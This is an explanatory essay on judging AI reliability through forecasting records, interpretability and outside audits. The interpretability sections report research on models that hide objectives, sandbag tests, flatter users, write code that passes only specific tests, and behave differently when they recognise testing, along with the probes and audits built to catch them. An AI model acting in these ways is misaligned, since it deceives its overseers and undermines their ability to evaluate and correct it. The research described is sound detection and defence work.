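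*I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the startup, Samaya, forecast company earnings more accurately than Wall Street 40 times out of 50. Fifty coin tosses would do that well less than once in 80,000 tries. But large American companies report earnings above the analysts' average estimate roughly three quarters of the time, partly because they encourage analysts to set low estimates. Someone who just added a cent to each estimate would therefore come closer than Wall Street about 37 times in 50. Samaya's forecasts may be far more accurate than that person's, but the number of wins doesn't show whether they are.

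### Scoring probabilities

Many forecasts are probabilities, which a single outcome can't prove right or wrong. The usual way to score them is a formula that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so lower is better.

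Suppose three chatbots estimate the chance of a clot for the same 100 patients with swollen calves, and scans later find clots in 20 of them. Chatbot A gives every patient the same probability. Chatbots B and C rate the same 20 patients as high-risk. Of these, 12 have clots, compared with 8 of the other 80.

| Chatbot | Probability for the 20 high-risk patients | Probability for the other 80 | Calibrated? | Brier score |
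|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
| B | 60% | 10% | Yes | 0.12 |
| C | 100% | 0% | No | 0.16 |

For B, the high-risk patients contribute 12 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.6² = 4.8 and the others contribute 8 × 0.9² + 72 × 0.1² = 7.2. The total is 12, or 0.12 per patient.

A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 60% likely happen 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. Chatbot A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide whom to scan. C sorts patients as well as B does, but its overconfidence cancels the entire benefit of that sorting. C also told eight people with clots that they had no chance of having one.

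Good calibration overall can hide a bias in one area. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically biased.

Someone with records for several systems doesn't have to choose just one. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction*, recommends averaging their forecasts and giving more weight to those with better records. One such rule is

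weight = e^(−η × total penalty so far)

where η sets how quickly a forecaster loses weight for its errors. If η is 0.5, B's total of 12 gives it about 7.4 times the weight of A, whose total is 16. If B now gives a new patient a 60% chance of a clot and A gives 20%, the weighted average is 55%.

With a suitable η, rules of this kind guarantee that, whatever the outcomes, their average penalty per question exceeds that of the best forecaster in the group by no more than a fixed margin for a given number of questions. This margin halves whenever the number of questions quadruples. Herrmann stresses that the novice must be able to learn the outcomes, so the method works only for claims that become exoteric. It is also limited by the forecasters available, since the average of chatbots that all miss the same clots will miss them too.

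### How many cases does it take?

As with random tests of a program, a user who has seen a chatbot handle 300 cases without a mistake can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%). The failure must have been possible in each case. Showing that a chatbot misses fewer than 1% of clots takes 300 patients with clots, which means scanning about 1,500 people if one in five has a clot.

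Telling a good system from a slightly better one takes many test cases. A hospital that wants a system to be right more than 90% of the time might test it on 180 cases and require at least 169 correct answers. A system that is right exactly 90% of the time has just under a 5% chance of passing, while one that is right 95% of the time has about an 80% chance. With far fewer cases, the hospital would have to accept more of the worse systems or reject more of the better ones. To compare these two systems with each other on separate sets of cases, it would need about 340 cases for each.

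These figures are valid only if the cases are independent, and often they aren't. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the company's forecasters on 16 races, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket, a prediction market. (Both scores count Alaska as a Democratic win, although the vote count there was unfinished.) Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters were more confident than the market that the Democrats would win in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and all three did. One good judgement about the national mood could explain much of their lead, so the 16 races may amount to only a few independent tests.

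Testing can't show that a system has a very low failure rate. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini discussed the requirement that critical aircraft software fail no more than once in a billion hours. One copy of the program would take about 114,000 years to run that long. They also showed that someone who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, and has no other information, should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. They doubted that other kinds of evidence could close the large gap between what testing can show and what the requirement demands.

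To show that a chatbot misses fewer than one clot in 100,000, its developer would need a record of the same version of the model assessing about 300,000 patients with clots and missing none.

### Have AI systems matched the best human forecasters?

ForecastBench has one of the largest public records of AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, releases questions in rounds of 500. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program writes from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. People and AI systems give probabilities, and the institute scores these forecasts as the answers become known.

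In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for up-to-date information and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

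The institute tested each system against the assumption that it was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if that assumption is true. It was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they conclude that a difference is real. But a high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, because a small sample can produce one even when they differ. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had answers by August.

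The institute itself cautions that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, because it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It also cautions that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the margins of error overlap so much that the evidence fits parity better than a win for AI.

Good Judgment replied a week later. *Not So Fast* argues that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and barely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. It adds that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend more on a good database than on judgement. The company has an obvious commercial interest in human forecasters staying ahead, so its objections are worth checking. They mostly hold up, and the institute itself concedes that the human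 baseline is old.

The comparison may also have favoured people in one respect. A reader of an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that the human score is the median of a group of superforecasters, which tends to beat any one member, while most AI entries at the time were single models. Cassi's system combines several models, so comparing it with the group is fairer.

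Early results have misled people before. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in March 2026 on a preliminary ranking based only on dataset questions, but three of them had fallen below by mid-April as more questions resolved. By July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters, so the AI systems' lead on these questions now looks more solid.

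### The price in the question

ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price with each market question, about ten days before their forecasts are due. A good score might therefore reflect the market's judgment rather than the forecaster's. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, Dominus (2026) tried to measure what the forecasters had added to the market price. Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests.

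The correction is necessary because some forecasters will beat the market by luck. About 90 of the 527 were not clearly worse than the market. If none of them had a real advantage, about two would still appear to beat it by chance at the usual level of confidence. Two did, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey response in which one superforecaster made the same point about AI systems passing the human mark: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

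Dominus still gives some weight to both uncorrected results (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters), because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had done best on much the same questions.

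The figure of 442 also needs correcting. Dominus describes these forecasters as having lost to the price shown in the question, but the scores compare them with the price on the day their forecasts were due. That later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the price shown. A forecaster who copied the price shown would therefore usually have lost too, although entrants with web access could have looked up the later one. The price shown is an easier test, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries still did no better than copying it.

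Another comparison suggests how much seeing the market price improves a model's forecasts. ForecastBench reports scores on an index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The institute ran its own baseline models on the same market questions with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged.

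At least one model did little more than copy the market prices it saw. Good Judgment quotes the institute's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A close match doesn't always mean copying, since two accurate forecasters will often agree. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

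Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system did only as well as the market, and according to its explanation for one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

A forecaster may reasonably consult the market, just as a doctor may consult a colleague. But users can usually look up a market price themselves, and a record built on prices is weak evidence of how well the system will do on questions that have no market. Medical AI can have the same problem. Suppose a diagnostic system did well on hospital records that included the referring doctor's note, "possible clot". Some of its success would be due to that doctor, and the system might do worse for a man at home with a swollen calf and no such note.

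Borrowing can also damage a community's expertise. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists who toss the same coin to estimate how often it lands heads. All of them can see how accurately the others have predicted past tosses. Communities whose members also adopted some of the opinions of whoever had the best record ended up less accurate than those whose members relied only on their own tosses. They were also worse at recognising their real experts, because they settled too early on the opinions of a few members. Prediction markets could suffer in a similar way if AI forecasters rely on prices while traders rely on AI forecasters.

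Published scores can also change while the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters made their predictions on one day in July 2024, but their index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. According to Dominus, the index fell because it depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions. Anyone who compared a system's August score with the superforecasters' April score would have underrated the system.

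### People and bots on the same questions

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids several of these problems. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten bots on the same questions at about the same time, and it hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It chooses the bots by their scores on a separate set of questions, so a bot picked because it was lucky gains no advantage in the comparison.

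Metaculus scores each yes-or-no question by comparing the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of zero means the bots and the Pros tied, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the true outcome a 60% chance, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, while a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 59.3%.

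| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, which means only that the data can't separate the teams. The spring result is more informative because Metaculus gave a 95% confidence interval for it, from −4.87 to 2.37. A gap as large as 2025's is well outside that range, so the bots have improved.

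In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as saying that the Pros led "by a large margin". That was true of most of the earlier contests but not of the recent ones. In the summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten bots.

Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup that is open to anyone. In the spring of 2026, a bot from the company Preseen came third, behind two people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he warns that these results are more like exhibitions than strict contests. The cup has only about fifty questions, and luck plays a large part. Midway through the summer, one of Preseen's bots was in 40th place, and only two of the ten leading people from the spring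 were still in the top ten.

Together, the two programmes suggest that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on short-term questions with clear answers. The Metaculus evidence is stronger because the AI systems and people answered the same questions, so the comparison doesn't depend on extrapolating from 2024. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

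### When a good record stops helping

A track record describes the version of the system that produced it. Metaculus lets bot makers improve their bots during a season, so one season's score can cover several versions. Goldman argues that when an expert has proved herself, novices can reasonably expect something similar from the people she trains. By the same reasoning, a developer's next model deserves some credit for its predecessor's record, but it could still be worse at a particular task. Users can't reliably test it on the old questions, because it may have learned the outcomes in training. It needs a new record, and the developer may have replaced it by the time 180 new questions have resolved.

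An AI system that does well on one kind of question may do worse on another. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. AI systems have improved since, and the institute is preparing a new test.

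Questions about cause and effect are even harder to score, because nobody can rerun real events to see what would have happened otherwise. The institute is therefore testing such questions in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

Human forecasters' track records have the same limit. Superforecasters have the best record on geopolitical events, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that they and the general public most underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress. AI researchers did better but were still too cautious. Alexander gives an example from the summer of 2026, when leading forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems.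 One surprise doesn't show that a 5% forecast was wrong, but Todd describes a consistent pattern of underestimation.

Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

Some forecasts can't be checked soon enough for the result to be useful. In the July blog post, two AI forecasters estimated the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One said 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same articles. Nobody will be able to score these forecasts for years, and by then both AI systems will be long obsolete. A good record on questions that resolve within months gives some support to such forecasts, though how much is a matter of judgement.

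In medicine, the outcome may never reach the record. If the chatbot tells the man with the swollen calf that he has a strain, he may stay at home and recover, and nobody will find out whether he had a small clot. If he gets worse, the hospital that finds the clot will probably not tell the chatbot's developer. The patients who get scans are mostly those a doctor already suspected of having a clot. A record that counted only scanned patients would leave out people the chatbot had wrongly persuaded not to see a doctor.

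## What can looking inside the model show?

When the man describes his swollen calf, the chatbot turns his words into long lists of numbers and passes them through dozens of layers of calculation before it replies. He sees only the reply, but the developer can record the numbers at every layer. Interpretability researchers study this internal activity to find out what a model represents and how it reaches its outputs. This evidence is appealing because it does not have to rely on what the model says. If the activity indicated a clot but the chatbot told the man he had a strain, the developer would have a reason to doubt the chatbot's honesty, even if its written reasoning looked sound.

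### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents a statement as true. They collect a few hundred statements that people have labelled true or false, such as "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal" and "Lisbon is the capital of Norway". They run the model on each one and record its activity at one layer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, this is a list of 3,584 numbers for each word or part of a word. A standard statistical method then gives each number a weight, so that a weighted sum separates the true statements from the false ones as well as possible:

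score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₅₈₄x₃₅₈₄ + b

probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

These weights are the probe. When there are more weights than labelled statements, the method can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so a good fit proves little. The probe has to work on statements that weren't used to fit it, preferably of a different kind. Researchers often report its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, which would be 50% for random guessing.

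Researchers can build a lie detector in the same way, by labelling a model's answers as honest or dishonest. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on lies about 12 geographical facts that perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. A stricter test would use lies in a different format. In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found a similar failure in probes that did well on plain statements but badly on statements containing "not".

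### Features and causal tests

A sparse autoencoder can point researchers to things they didn't think to label, which a probe can't do. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a large dictionary of "features", using only a few at a time. Researchers then look at which texts activate a feature and guess what it represents. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet.

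Probes and features both show correlations. A feature might be active whenever a message mentions a clot and still have no effect on the diagnosis. To test for an effect, researchers change the model's internal activity and watch the output. They can strengthen a feature (steering) or copy activity from one run of the model into another (patching). If strengthening a "clot" feature makes the model recommend a scan, the feature can influence the answer.

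*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing a model's internal activity could correct its mistakes on 400 short medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard according to doctors. The model, Qwen 2.5 7B, caught 65 of the hazards and missed 79. An autoencoder found 3,695 features in the model that were associated with hazards, but setting the top 20 to the levels typical of cases the model had got right corrected none of the misses. The autoencoder was trained on only these 400 cases, so a better one might do more. Pushing the model's activity strongly in the direction that separated caught hazards from missed ones corrected 19 misses but made the model miss 4 hazards it had caught before. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 misses and caused 5 new ones, no better than pushing in a random direction.

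### Honest and still wrong

A truth probe can help test a chatbot's honesty, but not its competence. If the chatbot has learned that calf pain after a flight is nearly always muscular, a good probe will show that it represents "this is a strain" as true when a patient reports such pain. Its diagnosis is then honest, but the patient may still have a clot.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable system with enough information gives true answers whenever it gives honest ones. But to rely on this result, a developer has to establish that the system is capable enough. That requires known outcomes, such as scans, because a truth probe can't establish it.

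When a model has no reason to hide anything, looking inside it may reveal little more than asking it would. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from a large number of responses and compared them with a single stated probability. For the best models, the stated probability accounted for over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power, but for weak models it was a much poorer summary. Because the study inferred beliefs from outputs, it could not have distinguished a model that consistently concealed a belief from one that didn't hold it.

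### Whose beliefs does the probe read?

A subtler difficulty comes from the labels. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. One plan lets a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so the diamond still seems to be there. To predict that video, the AI must somehow represent the tampering. The problem is how to train it to report such things when people can't see them.

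The obvious method is to train a "reporter" on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts into words what the AI represents, while the human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers on easy cases, but when a thief makes the video look normal, only the direct translator reports the theft.

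Mistakes in the labels make it more likely that fitting will produce the wrong probe. Suppose doctors label 1,000 diagnoses and get 30 wrong, while the model represents all 1,000 correctly. A probe that reads the model's representation of the correct diagnosis will match 970 labels, while one that reads its representation of what a doctor would say will match all 1,000. Fitting to these labels will therefore select the second probe, which will fail when the model is right and doctors are wrong, where a developer would most want it to work.

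Friedl and colleagues formalized the argument as theorems about training. If evaluators make mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible under their feedback will imitate them. Even if evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some on other cases, a method that judges systems only by performance may produce an imitator. The theorems don't cover methods that use internal evidence to avoid selecting an imitator, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as a possible source of feedback. But a probe fitted to human labels has much the same problem, because it could learn to imitate the people who labeled the data.

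An early experiment was fairly encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, from 2023, describes models that make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Even then, probes could usually recover the correct answer. The best method closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between the prompts with false answers and those with true ones, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. The researchers knew the right answers, so the experiment could not test questions that people can't answer.

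### Searching for planted flaws

To test whether a method can detect a hidden flaw, researchers need a model that they know has one. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the reward model that scored it, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the hidden objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites this as a success for interpretability. But the team that failed could neither look inside the model nor see its training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much looking inside contributed. The teams also didn't examine any models without a hidden objective, which might have produced false alarms.

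*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, did include innocent models. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on tests to hide what they could do, and the other three had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three innocent models. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model innocent.

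The probes correctly signaled deception in one sandbagger, but the harmless oddities also triggered them. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so improvement alone didn't prove sandbagging. Only one team investigated, and it had few models, so the results can't establish a general success rate. They do show how badly a competent team can do when someone is trying to mislead it.

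In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could repeat the search many times. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The investigator could always chat with a model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts for each model and tool.

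| Extra tool | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI gives the model many texts to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI makes the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes the openings of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' study work without access to the model's internals. Internal tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing. When that training was stronger, these tools made the investigator slightly less successful. Steering towards honesty did worst, partly because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

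These success rates are based on lenient scoring, because the investigator could make ten guesses about each model and needed only one to be correct. Every model also had a planted flaw, so the rates don't show how often the investigator would report a flaw in a model without one.

### How the flaw got there

Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to see. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same three harmless quirks in small models using seven methods. One quirk was mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. The researchers adjusted the training so that different versions showed each quirk about equally often. They then tried to detect each quirk from the models' internal activity alone, during conversations on other subjects.

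One of the tools Szablewski and colleagues used was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had learned the quirk directly. The researchers also trained 96 "students" on the outputs of models with a quirk. The oracle's success rate was 16.3% for these students, and 5.6% for students whose teachers had learned from preferred and rejected answers. One possible explanation is that unnatural training texts leave traces inside a model, which a student doesn't inherit because it is trained only on its teacher's ordinary replies.

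The strongest results also required a copy of the model from before the flaw, which a developer may not have if the flaw arose by itself. Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about a billion parameters (the numbers set during training), so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. Still, the spread among them is a good reason not to rely on a test that plants flaws in only one way.

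*How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that a model with a planted flaw should otherwise remain as capable as the original. It reports that the studies by Marks and by Szablewski measured how often their models showed the planted behaviour, but not whether the models kept their general chat ability. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to naturally occurring ones.

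### Deception probes in use

The best-known results for deception probes come from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research in 2025. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers, and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. The honest answers came from ordinary conversations unrelated to deception, which probably made them easier to recognise.

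Even at these rates, most alarms would be false if deception were rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 answers, the probe would flag at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. A single flag is therefore far too weak to establish that a model was deceptive, but flags can still help decide which answers people should review, because a flagged answer is about 90 times as likely to be deceptive as one picked at random.

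Unfamiliar kinds of deception are harder to detect. Later in 2025, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues tested lie detectors on seven collections of lies by open models and found that they systematically missed some kinds, especially where the conversation alone didn't reveal the lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for probes aimed at particular kinds of deception. Getting probes to work on unfamiliar data was still a research problem in September 2026, when *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* appeared. In November 2026, *The Geometry of Lies* proposed combining evidence about what a model knows with evidence about the persona it has adopted.

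Developers have nevertheless started to use internal evidence. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic looked for internal signs that the model recognised it was being tested, suppressed those signs, and checked whether the model then behaved worse. In some tests it did. This is a good use of a causal test because it addresses a weakness of behavioural testing and people can observe the resulting behaviour. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points out that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods. Google has also put probes into live versions of Gemini, but to detect misuse by users, not deception by the model.

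### The 53-point gap

Konrad and colleagues, whose paper on the "open-box fallacy" appeared in May 2026, argue that internal evidence should not decide whether an organisation may deploy an AI system. Part of their case is a 53-point gap between the hazards that a general-purpose model detected internally in medical cases and those it acted on. The figure comes from the study by Basu and colleagues, in which a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUROC of 98.2% and the model's replies flagged 45.1% of the hazards:

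98.2 − 45.1 = 53.1

Subtracting the model's 45.1% from the probe's AUROC mixes two kinds of measurement. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above harmless ones, while 45.1% is the share of hazards that the model caught. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96.3% of the 400 cases correctly and the model 70.3%, a gap of 26 points.

The 45.1% figure also understates how well the model did. A program checked whether each reply flagged a hazard by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor". It missed replies that said "contact the patient's healthcare provider", even though the model had been told it was helping a care coordinator, not the patient. Scored with a better program, the model caught 72.9% of the hazards, and Basu and colleagues' own version of the gap fell to 25 points.

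It also isn't clear that the probe measured what the model knew. A single doctor wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of them contained hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 of them contained hazards. Someone with no medical knowledge who called every doctor-written case hazardous and every patient message safe would have been right 80% of the time, more often than the model under the original scoring. The probe may have learned partly to recognise who had written the text. A probe at the first layer, before the model had done much with the words, already had an AUROC of 96.4%. Most of the signal may therefore have been in the wording of the cases, and the probe may have learned from the doctors' labels how to use it.

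So the 53-point figure is poor evidence that the model knows about a danger and fails to act. Konrad and colleagues also describe it in their abstract as a gap between internal representations and "output correction", but the figure doesn't measure attempts at correction. The steering experiments are better evidence of such a gap, since even the best method left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected.

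### Should internal evidence decide?

Konrad and colleagues' main argument is that AI should face checks for each particular use, much as surgeons do, and it doesn't depend on the number. A hospital lets a surgeon operate because she has passed examinations, worked under supervision and had her results monitored, without asking for a theory of how her brain makes decisions. Internal evidence can contribute, but people don't need it where they can check the outputs independently, and it isn't enough where nobody monitors the system or answers for the harm it does.

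New laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. In a May 2026 paper, Seth and Sankarapu argue that passing more tests of the same sort can't settle whether a model has one, because a model that conceals an objective throughout testing leaves the same record as one that never had it.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a version of this. Suppose two chatbots are identical except that the second diagnoses a strain whenever the user mentions a certain small airline. If no test case mentions the airline, both give the same answers and get the same scores for accuracy, calibration and anything else based on those answers. Only something beyond the test results, such as the second chatbot's internal calculations, could distinguish them. The theorem doesn't show that today's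 tools for looking inside a model would find the difference, and a tester who happened to mention the airline would find it without those tools.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability is not yet mature enough to provide the missing evidence. They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer supports a specific claim with three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, a patching experiment, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would reproduce each result. They take seriously the objection that a developer might train a model to satisfy the probe without making it safer. They hope that three different methods would be harder to game than one, and they would reconsider if trials showed that internal evidence did no better than good behavioural tests.

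The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. For a chatbot that assesses swollen calves, a trial comparing its assessments with scans would show how often it misses clots, and Konrad and colleagues are right that nobody needs to understand how it works first. But as Seth and Sankarapu point out, such a trial can't rule out a hidden objective that affects the chatbot's behavior only in other situations. A clean result from internal tools can't rule one out either, because these tools often missed the flaws planted in the experiments.

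Nanda (2025), who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, reached a similar view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He doesn't expect current lines of research, including interpretability, to produce highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems. He still wants to invest in interpretability as one of several layers of defence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work.

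### When an AI does the interpreting

A probe produces a number by a fixed rule, whereas an activation oracle produces fluent sentences about what another model is "thinking". Those sentences are another AI's assessment, and they may sound equally credible when wrong. AI systems now do much of the other work too. In the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues and by Szablewski and colleagues, language models investigated the flawed models and also graded the guesses about their flaws. Grading was easier because the graders knew which flaw to look for.

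Testing an AI interpreter on models with planted flaws shows how often it finds them, though only for flaws planted in the ways tested. Szablewski and colleagues also estimated how often a method would seem to succeed by chance, by scoring its results from models with one quirk as if those models had a different quirk. Karvonen and colleagues have one AI predict a model's behaviour with the help of an interpretability tool and another predict it without the tool. If the first AI predicts no better, the tool's reports have added nothing useful, even if they sound insightful.

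An interpretation can also suggest an experiment on the model. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models was biased against AI regulation. By chatting alone, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because it saw features related to regulation and asked the model about AI policy, and the answers revealed the bias. But the investigator didn't always know what to ask. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The autoencoder showed features related to the format of such problems, and the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding.

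Suppose an oracle reports that the chatbot's internal activity pointed to a clot, but that the chatbot answered "strain" because the man had typed that he hoped it was only a strain. The developer can delete that sentence, rerun the conversation many times, and do the same with other patients' messages. If the diagnosis often changes to a possible clot, the developer has found a problem with the chatbot's honesty and no longer needs to rely on the oracle's report. If nothing changes, the oracle's explanation is probably wrong. The man still needs the ultrasound in both cases, because the test doesn't show whether he has a clot.

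## What can outside auditors show?

The man with the swollen calf can't compare the chatbot's past diagnoses with other patients' scans or examine the model's internal activity. Someone else could do both and publish the results, and one good study would help everyone who asks the chatbot about a sore leg. In an external audit, an organization that did not build a system examines the system or claims about it. If the man relies on an audit, he doesn't have to take the word of the chatbot or its developer, but he does have to trust the auditor, who may be careless, poorly informed or too eager to please the developer.

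### How an audit works

Auditors need a claim that could turn out to be false. "Our chatbot is safe for medical questions" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that a named version of the chatbot urges at least 95% of patients who have a clot to see a doctor that day. Anyone with the chatbot and a set of patients' scan results could test that. Claims about a company are harder to audit than claims about a model's accuracy. If a developer says that AI has not yet doubled the pace of its research, nobody can test this by using the chatbot, because the evidence is in the company's files.

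In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, than check off what companies say about themselves.

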